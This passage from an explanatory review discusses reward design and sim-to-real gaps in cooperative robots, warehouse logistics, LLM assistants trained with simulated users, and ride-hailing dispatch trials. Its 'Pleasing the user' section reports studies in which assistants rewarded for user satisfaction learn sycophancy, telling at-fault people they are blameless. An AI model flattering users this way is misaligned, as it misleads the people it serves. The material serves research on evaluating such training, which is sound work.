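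None of these reward terms measures how hard the robot pulls on its partner. This makes no difference to a simulated carrier, but a person could finish a successful trial with sore arms. That would be an objective gap, because the reward leaves out the strain on the person.

### A person in the second carrier's place

During training, each policy receives as inputs its partner's movements and hand positions, the state of the load, and the distances to nearby obstacles. For the physical trials, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second carrier with a person and used a motion-capture system to feed the person's movements into the same inputs. The robot's policy stayed fixed, so it could respond to the person only in ways it had already learned.

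This method needs no recordings of people for training, unlike the virtual players in the common-pool game, but it does need motion capture, which few workplaces have.

The physical trials included only one comparison policy, which served as both the scripted and the single-policy baseline. It was trained with a scripted partner whose height, speed and heading varied at random but which never learned. It had the same reward and the same two billion training steps as the policy it was compared with. In nine simulated scenarios, the baseline succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 77.1–82.1% for policies trained with a learning partner. The results with a person were as follows.

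| Task | Trained with a scripted partner | Trained with a learning partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a load round turns | 5 of 5 (74.2 s) | 5 of 5 (65.2 s) |
| Carrying through tight spaces | 2 of 5 (101.6 s) | 5 of 5 (81.5 s) |
| Handling a very long load | 2 of 5 (113.6 s) | 4 of 5 (86.9 s) |

### What five trials can establish

Four successes in five look twice as good as two in five. But suppose both policies actually succeed 60% of the time with the long load. The chance of at least four successes in five is then

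5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34,

and the chance of at most two is about 0.32. Neither result would be surprising. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 28% to over 99% after four successes in five, and from 5% to 85% after two in five.

If the policies were equally good, the six successes in these ten trials would be split at least as unevenly as four and two about 52% of the time. Even a split at least as uneven as the one for tight spaces, five against two, would turn up about 17% of the time.

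Across the two carrying tasks, the learning partner's policy succeeded in nine of ten trials and the other policy in four of ten. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The learning partner's policy also finished faster and tilted the load less, so it is probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. If the same person carried every load, the trials are also weak evidence of how well the policies would work with other people. Distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 40% would take about 25 trials per policy.

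The two policies also used different learning algorithms, so even a clear difference between them couldn't be attributed to the training partner alone. Both used the same reward, so the trials can't show whether another reward would have worked better.

### Why one learning partner might be enough

It is a little surprising that a robot trained with one learning partner did well with people, because Overcooked agents trained only with copies of themselves did badly. Zhang and colleagues argue that two carriers learning together encounter many unusual situations, which prepares the robot for unusual partners. Training with untrained partners seems to have helped Overcooked agents in much the same way.

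I suspect the waypoints matter at least as much, because the planner has already chosen the route and the carriers don't have to agree on a direction the way the Overcooked cooks did. A person can also compensate when the robot drifts off course, which raises the robot's success rate.

People may still differ in how they want a job done. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Assistax* for care tasks such as feeding and tooth brushing. They trained 630 simulated patients for each task and involved no real ones. The simulated patients had varied disabilities and preferences about the robot's force, speed and number of separate touches. These preferences accounted for 40–50% of the maximum reward per step. Robots coordinated less well with patients whose combinations of preferences were new to them, but the gap narrowed considerably when the training and test patients were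 similar.

### Chasing prey in the Robotarium

Trials without people largely remove the population gap, because the robots work with the same policies they trained with. The dynamics gap is the main one that remains.

The Robotarium is a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it for more than 200 physical runs, covering eight tasks and four learning algorithms. In most tasks, the robots did roughly as well as in simulation. The gap between simulated and physical performance was much larger in two tasks, including one in which robots chase a more agile "prey" robot. For this task, the researchers also trained policies with random noise added to the actions. The table shows the average number of times the robots tagged the prey, with 15 physical runs per row.

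| Algorithm | Training | Simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | Standard | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| PQN | With noise | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| QMIX | Standard | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| QMIX | With noise | 1.7 | 1.8 |

With standard training, QMIX did better on the robots than in simulation. A researcher choosing between the algorithms in the simulator would have picked PQN, which may have been the wrong choice, but 15 runs are too few to be sure. Jain and colleagues explain that a small difference in a robot's position can send the prey in another direction, and the physical and simulated runs then have little in common. They conclude that a simulator may be accurate for one robot but not for a team.

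The paper also reports that noise can reduce the gap between simulation and reality. For PQN, the gap shrank only proportionally, while the absolute difference grew from 1.4 to 2.0 tags. For QMIX, the gap nearly closed, but partly because the physical score fell. The better argument for noise is that PQN's physical score almost tripled. Only the training conditions changed, and the paper reports no change to the reward.

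The robots did not collide in any of the reported runs. A fixed safety rule alters any command that would cause a collision, so the lack of collisions is not evidence of what the policies had learned.

### Model cars with different control software

A simulator may also differ from the real system in its software. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three 1:18-scale model cars. Each car had trained on an individual reward for following its path and driving fast, with penalties for collisions and near misses.

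The researchers ran the policies in the training simulator, in a "digital twin" (a more realistic simulator fitted to data from the real cars) and on the cars themselves, with 27 runs in each setting.

| | How the policy controls the car | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Metres out of lane per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | Directly | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| Digital twin | Through a path-following program | 2.10 | 38.8 |
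| Physical cars | Through a path-following program | 4.49 | 41.1 |

The twin and the physical cars use the same control software, so the rise from 2.10 to 4.49 collisions comes from added realism, such as motor delays and errors in locating the cars. Runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. The earlier rise, from 0.37 to 2.10, is statistically clearer but harder to interpret, because the twin adds both the path-following program and more realistic physics. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute the better lane keeping to the program, because it smooths out abrupt steering.

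They kept the reward and policies unchanged for the real cars but limited the number of cars, because early trials with five led to frequent collisions and repeated manual intervention. The 4.49 therefore applies to a setting they chose to be manageable.

### Starting from awkward positions

*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot cars that lift blocks and ramps to build structures. In the training simulator, all the cars finish each action at the same moment. Real cars take longer to turn than to drive straight, so one car may still be turning when its teammate starts the next move. This leads to arrangements the policies were never trained on.

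The researchers ran trained policies in a slower, more realistic simulator and collected the states that arose. They then retrained the policies in the original simulator, starting from some of those states. The reward stayed the same, with points for each correctly placed block and a larger bonus for finishing.

Zhao and colleagues report a 20% improvement in transfer to reality in their abstract, but they measured it in the more realistic of their two simulators. There, the rate at which the cars finished building a set of letters rose by 20 percentage points, from 46.67% to 66.67%. They say they call the gap between the two simulators the "sim-to-real gap" for simplicity. They show the physical cars building and competing but give no success rates for them.

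With the new starting states, successes rose from 14 of 30 attempts to 20 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for combining the new starting states with another change, in which the simulator randomly replaced 30% of actions with a stop. The combination succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts.

### Football with oversized robots

Making a training simulator more realistic doesn't always improve results on real robots. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) used a shared reward to train pairs of small humanoid robots to score goals together. Their simulator treats the robots as rectangles and leaves out the mechanics of walking. They then changed one feature of the simulator at a time and tested the resulting policies on real robots, with ten attempts from each of six starting positions.

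| Training simulator | Successes in 60 physical attempts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50 |
| Wrong walking speed | 37 |
| Robots at their real size | 31 |
| No randomness when a robot pushes the ball | 17 |

The full method makes the simulated robots about four times their real size, which Labiosa and Hanna suggest taught them to keep farther apart. Without randomness in how the ball was pushed, policies rarely kicked and instead relied on pushes that worked perfectly in the simulator.

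The full method also halves the width of the goal during training, to force the robots to aim accurately. This needn't change the reward formula, but a shot that would score on the real field can miss in training. Of all the changes in these robot studies, this one comes closest to changing the reward. It seems to have helped, at least in a detailed simulator with a stationary defender, where policies trained with the smaller goal succeeded in 79–84% of attempts from the three starting positions, compared with 13–53% for those trained with a real-sized goal.

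### Making each action do the same thing

In *IDEA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two wheeled vehicles a short list of actions, such as driving 20 cm forward. A controller on each vehicle corrects the vehicle's movement until it has gone the right distance. In physical tests, the 20 cm command moved the vehicles 19.4 cm on average, compared with 13.4–14.5 cm under three rival methods. The vehicles also signal to each other and start every action together, which adds some time.

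Judging by the reported failures, this method succeeded in 36 of 40 physical runs (ten on each of four navigation tasks), while the competing methods each succeeded in 14 to 21. This is much firmer evidence than five trials per task.

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much total reward a policy can lose:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ · L · ε / (1 − γ).

Here V is the discounted total reward, and ε is an upper bound on the average distance between the states an action leads to in reality and in simulation. L limits how steeply the expected reward can change with the state. If γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors in simulating each action may add up to a large loss.

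The proof assumes the same reward in both settings and only compares the same policy across them. It is therefore about policy transfer and would hold equally for a badly chosen reward. If a person held the other end of a load, ε would also have to cover how that person's movements differ from the simulated partner's. The robot's controller can correct the robot's own steps but not the person's.

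### Warehouse pickers who go where they are sent

In some warehouses, people walk the aisles picking items while robots carry the orders. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) trained policies for both in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*. The project involved Dematic, a warehouse automation company. A manager program assigns each robot and picker to a zone, and the worker's own policy chooses a location there. The manager's reward is the sum of the workers' rewards, and the aim is to complete more lines of customers' orders per hour. In simulation, the trained policies beat several hand-written industry rules.

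The simulated pickers are agents trained for the same goal as the robots, not models of people, and they always go to the locations their policies choose. A real picker would receive the policy's choice as an instruction, and might instead take a break or help a colleague. The simulator in effect assumes that every picker obeys, unlike the Nashville speed-limit simulator, where few drivers obeyed the signs. The pick rate also doesn't measure how far people walk or how tired they get.

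The scheme needs information that a warehouse may not have. Its agents observe one another's current positions and destinations, including those of the pickers. But Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) say in *CARVS* that most warehouses don't track workers in real time because the equipment is expensive. Their planner, a hand-designed algorithm with no learned reward, has data only on whether each robot is currently with a person.

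Li and colleagues also model delays that people cause. A robot has to stand still until a worker arrives and finishes loading it, and in a narrow aisle it blocks other robots. In some scenarios, planners designed for robots alone completed less than 10% as many tasks as they did at their best. Li and colleagues criticise Krnjaic and colleagues' scheme for not handling possible collisions, although in their own model human workers never block a robot's path.

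These warehouse results all come from simulators, so they don't show whether the schemes would work with real pickers. The same is true of *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), which trains a program to assign storage containers to human and robotic stations. Its simulator models differences between what people and robots can do but leaves out the physical details of the work.

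## Language-model assistants rewarded for joint results with simulated users

When a person and a chat assistant write an article together, they form a team whose result depends on both of them, although only the assistant learns from a reward. The assistant writes quickly, but the person knows what the article is for and may not say so, so the assistant has to find out what they want.

The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, mostly scores each reply on its own. When a user asks for an article, a complete draft therefore tends to score higher than a question about who will read it, even if the question would save several rounds of correction. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the assistant for how the whole conversation turns out. Having people continue every training conversation would be far too expensive, so a second language model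 simulates the user.

### Scoring a reply by the conversations that follow it

For each candidate reply, the training program continues the conversation several times, with the assistant and the simulated user taking turns. Wu and colleagues used three continuations of up to two further turns each. Every resulting conversation earns

R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement.

- **Task success** compares the final product with a reference: tests for computer code, the correct answer for a maths problem, or an existing article for a document.
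- **The text charge** stands for the user's effort. A token is a word or part of one. The weight λ is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so the charge reaches its limit at 10,000 and 2,000 tokens, and any text beyond that is free.
- **Engagement** is a score from 0 to 1 given by another language model, which acts as a judge and looks for things like relevant questions.

The reply's reward is the average score of its continuations. For example, a user asks for an article about cycling, and the assistant can either write a draft at once or ask who the readers are. All the scores in this example are invented.

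| Reply | Continuation | Task success | Text charge | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Draft | 2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Draft | 3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Question | 1 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Question | 2 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Question | 3 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The draft averages 0.50 and the question 0.90, so training makes the question more likely. A reward for the reply alone would probably favour the draft, because a question contains no article to score. Wu and colleagues show this in a coding task, where a judge of single replies preferred an answer that guessed the user's requirements over one that asked about them.

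This is a solution to the credit assignment problem. Both replies start from the same conversation, so the difference between their averages measures the effect of the choice of reply. Nobody can rewind a real conversation to try both replies, so the comparison needs a simulated user, and its accuracy depends on how closely that user matches real ones. If half of real users would leave when asked a question, and each abandoned conversation scored 0, the question's average would fall to 0.45 and the draft would be the better reply.

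The simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The designers gave it the target article and told it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, mention preferences and stop once satisfied, so its behavior came from their idea of a typical user. The virtual players in the common-pool game had instead learned their behavior from recordings.

### Gains in simulation and with people

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with two versions without this training, one given ordinary instructions and the other prompted to ask questions. They then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom wrote a document with one of the three assistants in at least eight exchanges. The table shows the change from the version with ordinary instructions to the trained one.

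| | With the simulated user | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Document quality | Overlap with the target article: 32.2 → 36.8 | Rated "very good": 39.3% → 56.9% |
| Engagement | Judge's score out of 100: 46 → 92 | Rated highly engaging: 42.6% → 63.8% |
| Effort | Assistant's text: down 20% | Time spent: down 10.4% |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% → 13.0% | Not tested |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% → 16.5% | Not tested |

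All three gains in document writing also appeared with real users. It is harder to tell whether they shrank, because no row uses the same measure for simulated users and people. The engagement measures are the most similar. The judge's score doubled in simulation, while the share of people who found the assistant highly engaging rose by half. The size of the human gain in document quality depends on the cut-off. The share of people who rated their document at least "good" rose only from 88.5% to 91.4%.

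The simulation and the human study disagree more clearly on effort. In simulation, the model prompted to ask questions produced 12% less text than the ordinary model. But in the human study, the trained assistant saved people 15.6% of their time compared with the prompted model and 10.4% compared with the ordinary one, which implies that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the ordinary one. One participant complained that the prompted model kept asking the same questions. The penalty on text doesn't count the time people spend answering repeated questions, so it ranked these two models in the wrong order.

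The paper's headline 18.5% gain in task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model: 5.1% for documents, 18.2% for code and 32.0% for maths. People tested only the document task, which had the smallest gain. The 17.6% increase in user satisfaction appears to be a rise of 17.6 percentage points in the share of top ratings for the document, since it matches the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%.

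Unlike most of the projects described so far, this one compared rewards. On the document task, assistants trained with the look-ahead reward generally did better than assistants trained with any of three rewards for the immediate reply. One of those three had the same components as the look-ahead reward but used no continuations, so the comparison isolates the effect of looking ahead quite well. However, Wu and colleagues made this comparison only with the simulated user. The people in the study compared a trained assistant with untrained ones, so their results can't show that looking ahead was what helped them.

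### The same reward with a more realistic user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied only the simulated user in the assistant's training. In one version, a language model was instructed to act as a user. In another, the researchers first trained that model on real users' messages from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. The assistant's reward was the average of two judges' scores for the whole conversation.

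Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write documents, choosing between two assistants' replies at every turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with imitation of real users, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
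| Trained with imitation, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

A 20-point gain in simulation brought no detectable gain with people, but the same reward produced a modest improvement when the simulated user was more realistic. The two assistants differed only in their training partner, so this is strong evidence that the population gap between simulated users and people matters.

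It is less clear why the role-played user failed here when Wu and colleagues had succeeded with one. The two projects used different models, rewards and training algorithms, and differences between their human tests may also matter. Suh and colleagues' participants picked the better of two replies and continued from there, which favours replies that look good immediately. They could therefore choose a reply that supplies a draft over one that asks a useful question. Wu and colleagues' participants stayed with one assistant throughout, which better suits a reward for the whole conversation.

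On a benchmark built from real conversations, using a more capable model to role-play the user did not produce significantly better assistants, but using a larger model to imitate real users did help. Adding personas to the role-play, such as an impatient user, closed part of the gap between the two methods.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 language models that played the same customers with the same customer-service agent. People's messages were short more often than GPT-4o's (29.0% compared with 1.0%) and polite less often (15.3% compared with 49.0%). People also gave their details a little at a time, while many simulated customers gave names and order numbers at the start. When a conversation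 went badly, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulated customers were more likely to try another approach.

All this makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. (The people were acting a part too, so customers with real money at stake might be further still from the simulation.)

The difference in difficulty between simulated and real users varies by task and by user group. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the shopping tasks with people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. Part of the first difference is probably luck, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five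 simulated runs each, and an agent can fail five times at a task it sometimes completes. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and its results with simulated users predicted its results with the former group less accurately.

Simulated users are especially unrealistic in their patience. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), simulated customers don't lose interest as some real customers do. This is a serious omission for a reward that looks ahead, because the question in the cycling example would be a mistake if the user left.

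*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user had asserted. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulated user, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

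The simulated user's objections depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that another model judged false, the simulated user objected 58.1% of the time, often contradicting the position it was supposed to hold, compared with 12.2% for real users. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to challenges more as people do, but they pushed back too often overall. Simulated users can therefore be too forgiving as customers and too quick to dispute facts in open conversation, and the pattern varies from model to model.

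### Observation, action, transition and reward

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting the failures of language-model agents the way roboticists sort those of robots, by the four parts of a Markov decision process (a Markov game with one agent). Its examples mostly concern agents that use software tools, such as a booking system. The scheme also fits simulated users fairly well, though one of the four categories is nearly empty.

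| Gap | Example from Liu and colleagues | Difference between simulated and real users |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the assistant reads | Typos, or a request in another language | Simulated messages are longer, tidier and more complete |
| Action: what the assistant can do | Several tools with confusingly similar names | None of the measured differences clearly belongs here |
| Transition: what happens next | A tool that fails to respond in time | Simulated users rarely leave, and push back at different moments |
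| Reward: how the result is scored | Accuracy counts, but delay and cost don't | Simulated users give kinder ratings, and automatic checks disagree with people |

Observation and transition overlap, because the user's next message is both what the assistant reads and the result of its last reply. Suh and colleagues treat the whole user as the transition function. But the distinction matters when fixing a simulated user. Huang showed the GPT model examples of real users' replies to similar challenges and endorsements. Its overall rate of pushback moved closer to the human rate, but it still pushed back about equally often against challenges and endorsements. Adding typos to a simulated user's messages presumably wouldn't teach it when to object either.

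The observation and transition rows describe the population gap, while the reward row describes an objective gap, which a perfect imitation of the user wouldn't close. The customer-service test passes a conversation if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of those people may have been wrong about what the agent had done, but an assistant trained on the automatic check would still be learning something other than what its users value.

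Liu and colleagues recommend remedies from robotics, including randomising the simulator during training, which here would mean varying the simulated users' habits. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) offers some support. It compares 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and finds large differences, but pairs of simulated users with complementary habits came closer to real users than either member did alone.

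### Whether simulated users rank assistants correctly

Inflated scores do little harm if the assistants still rank in the same order. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison used a single agent, so it can't show whether they do.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants to work on maths problems or documents. It divided the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, then compared the groups' average ratings with those from simulated conversations. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of ratings put the groups in the same order.

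| | Maths tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulated user | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with a personal profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Real conversations, rated by the same judge | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The last row separates two sources of error. Even with real conversations, the language model that gave the ratings disagreed somewhat with the people. The further drop to 0.77 and 0.70 comes from replacing people with simulated users and is much larger for documents, where users contribute more of the content.

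These correlations are respectable, but they probably overstate how well the method works. Dou and colleagues extracted each simulated user's profile from a real conversation with the person being simulated, so the simulation began with information that no designer has about future users. In document writing, people also gave most of the assistants similar ratings, apart from two weak ones, so a simulated user could achieve a fair correlation by rating those two low, even if it couldn't rank the others. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how assistants handle emotional situations, reports similar agreement with human rankings, at 0.82 for one simulated user and 0.70 for another.

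Ranking assistants is harder when one of them has trained on the simulation. Suh and colleagues' role-played user scored their two trained assistants almost equally, at 88.5 and 88.7, although people preferred the second. The simulator that imitated real users ranked those two correctly, at 72.9 and 82.5, but it also scored the role-play-trained assistant 12 points above the untrained one, although people saw no difference between them. The judges may partly explain these errors, since both trained assistants had learned to score highly with those same judges.

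### Pleasing the user

An assistant can also earn a good rating by telling people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. Rewarding satisfaction over a whole conversation could make sycophancy worse, because it gives the assistant more turns in which to flatter the user.

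In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained assistants whose reward was the simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation. In the standard version, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly want the assistant to tell them they are not to blame. The researchers varied that share from 0 to 50% and then gave the trained assistants 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had judged half the posters to be at fault.

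The untrained model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training with no validation-seekers left that share unchanged, and each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The assistant couldn't tell which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everyone. Asking for honesty barely helped. The share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who made no request.

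A more neutral reward reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's mood with a judge's rating of the whole conversation, using criteria that didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% increased endorsements by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The judge could still read the users' reactions, and satisfied users presumably made a conversation look better. Whether the reward was harmful depended on the simulated users, so designers can't judge such a reward without knowing the user population. The experiment mainly covers one small model and one kind of simulated user.

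The objection applies less directly to *CollabLLM*, because flattery can't make code pass its tests. Document writing is less protected from it. If the reward used the same scales as the published results, the trained assistant gained about 0.05 over the ordinary model for overlap with the target article, 0.05 for shorter text and 0.46 for engagement. More than four fifths of the improvement would then have come from a judge's rating of the conversation. That judge gave credit for relevant questions rather than agreement, and one participant criticised the ordinary model, not the trained one, for agreeing with "pretty much everything". This is mildly reassuring, but Wu and colleagues did not test for sycophancy.

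Training on real people's reactions wouldn't necessarily be safer than training on simulated ones. Huang's simulated user objected to most endorsements of false claims, so its reactions would teach an assistant to avoid them, but real users left nearly nine in ten unchallenged. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness as a way to evaluate assistants. Wu and colleagues' participants graded documents they had just helped to write. Independent readers who didn't know which assistant had been used could have shown whether the documents were better or the writers had merely enjoyed the conversation more.

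## How a trial could show that a reward scheme carried over

Most of the projects described so far, including Wu and colleagues' writing assistant, compared rewards only in simulation, if at all. To find out whether a reward scheme carried over, researchers have to test at least two rewards outside simulation.

### Two rewards, with everything else the same

In such a trial, researchers train policies on each reward with the same learning algorithm, simulator and training budget. They put the same safety guards on every policy and test them all on the same people or in the same places. Each reward needs several training runs, because a single run can fail by chance, as two out of five did with one of the Overcooked rewards. The rewards also need equal tuning. If researchers spend months adjusting the weights of one reward and take the other straight from a paper, the results will mostly reflect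 the difference in tuning.

The usual trial compares a new controller with the one it replaces. An operator needs this comparison to decide whether to switch, but the trial changes the learning method, the information the controller uses, how often it acts, and the reward all at once. The old controller often has no reward, so beating it can't show which reward is better.

### When the order holds and when it reverses

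The scores in this table are invented. They show how an old hand-written controller and policies trained on three rewards might perform in a simulator and in two cities.

| | Simulator | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Individual reward | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Mixed reward | 75 | 60 | 52 |
| Team reward | 90 | 66 | 40 |

Every controller does worse in both cities than in the simulator. In City 1 the order stays the same, so the team reward is still the right choice, even though its policy lost the most points. In City 2 the team reward falls from first to last among the three rewards, and a designer who trusted the simulator would give up 12 points by choosing it. A trial in City 2 that compared only the team-reward policy with the old controller would show an improvement from 30 to 40, but it would not show that both of the other rewards were better.

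Roboticists have the same problem when they use a simulator to choose between policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between simulated and real scores is a poor guide because it is unstable when the policies are about equally good and doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, and is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the three rewards in City 2 it is −0.5. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, also accounts for the size of each mistake, so swapping two policies that are nearly equal in reality adds almost nothing. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative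 to it, then averages these differences. In City 2 they are 5, 12 and 12, which average 9.7.

Studies of real robots differ widely on how well simulation predicts performance. For picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between results in its simulator and on 752 real tasks. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which compares nine models, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure of performance. All nine models did worse in reality, especially in tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging up mugs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were slightly too high in simulation, but suggests that a policy with a large lead in simulation will probably keep that lead in reality.

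These comparisons are of policies and involve no people, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards. But they suggest treating a narrow lead in a simulator as a tie.

### Interference in a shared system

Technology companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one version or the other. This works when one user's version doesn't affect anyone else. In a shared system it often does, a problem statisticians call interference.

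Suppose 120 people request a ride in the same hour, and the city has enough drivers for 100 of them. In a trial, a new dispatch policy handles half of the requests and assigns drivers slightly faster than the old one, which handles the rest. All 60 riders under the new policy get a car, but only 40 of the 60 under the old policy do. The new policy therefore appears to produce 50% more rides, but the city still had only 100 rides, and it would have 100 if the new policy handled every request.

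A trial can also understate the benefit. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ride-hailing company Lyft redesigned its dispatch. It notes that a policy that spreads drivers better around a city does so for both groups of users, so comparing the groups misses part of the benefit.

This is a particular problem for cooperative rewards, which are supposed to benefit others. In an A/B test, some of the benefit from a good group reward would go to users of the rival scheme and be counted in that scheme's favor.

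Holtz, Lobel and Liskovich (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured the size of such an error at Airbnb. They randomly split sellers between two experiments on the fees sellers pay. One assigned fees to individual sellers, and the other assigned them to clusters of sellers. By comparing the results, they estimated that 32.6% of the effect found in the individual-seller experiment was due to interference. They treat this as a lower bound.

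### How Lyft and DiDi choose a driver

Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting requests and the available drivers, then chooses the set of rider-driver pairs with the highest total weight. Sending the nearest driver to each rider in turn can make the total pickup time longer. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, rider 1 is two minutes from driver B and three from driver A. A minute later, rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to rider 1, A must go to rider 2, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2 would have taken 8 minutes.

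A weight based only on pickup time or distance also ignores where the trip leaves the driver. Lyft therefore estimates a value for each place and time: the money a driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. Leaving out the discounts for long trips and likely cancellations, the weight of a match is

fare + value of the destination − value of the driver's present position.

Suppose a driver is in a place worth $100. A $20 trip to a suburb worth $60 has a weight of 20 + 60 − 100 = −20. A $15 trip to an airport worth $110 has a weight of +25, so the cheaper trip is the better match.

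The learning algorithm treats each driver as an agent whose reward is the driver's own fares, with nothing for idle time. In *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Tang and colleagues describe a similar system at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. They call it a cooperative multi-agent system whose objective is the sum of all the drivers' incomes. But the drivers don't learn from this reward. The platform learns one set of values for all of them, and a conventional optimiser coordinates them by matching them with trips, which they can decline.

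DiDi has a separate objective for passengers, which is to keep the average pickup distance short. Qin and colleagues explain that if the weight depended only on the fare, the platform would serve the most expensive trips first whenever requests outnumbered drivers, and might repeatedly ignore people who wanted short trips. The company noticed this objective gap in time. Qin and colleagues also expect the value-based weight to make the system fairer to drivers, because subtracting the value of a driver's current position favours those waiting in poor locations when there are more drivers than requests.

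### Switching a whole city between policies

Both companies use a switchback experiment to avoid interference. The whole city runs on one policy for a block of time, then on the other, so the two policies never compete for drivers.

Azagirre and colleagues illustrate Lyft's method with one-hour blocks. A random draw decides which policy runs in the first hour, and the other policy runs in the second. Another draw decides the third hour, and so on through the week. In the second week, the two policies swap hours, so neither benefits from having more Friday evening hours. Each region has its own draws. DiDi used three-hour blocks and reversed the order on alternate days.

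The weakness of this design is carry-over. When the policy changes, drivers are still where the previous policy left them. Lyft found that most measures took two to three hours to settle, so it needed blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. Qin and colleagues warn that the benefits of a far-sighted policy may appear during the other policy's block.

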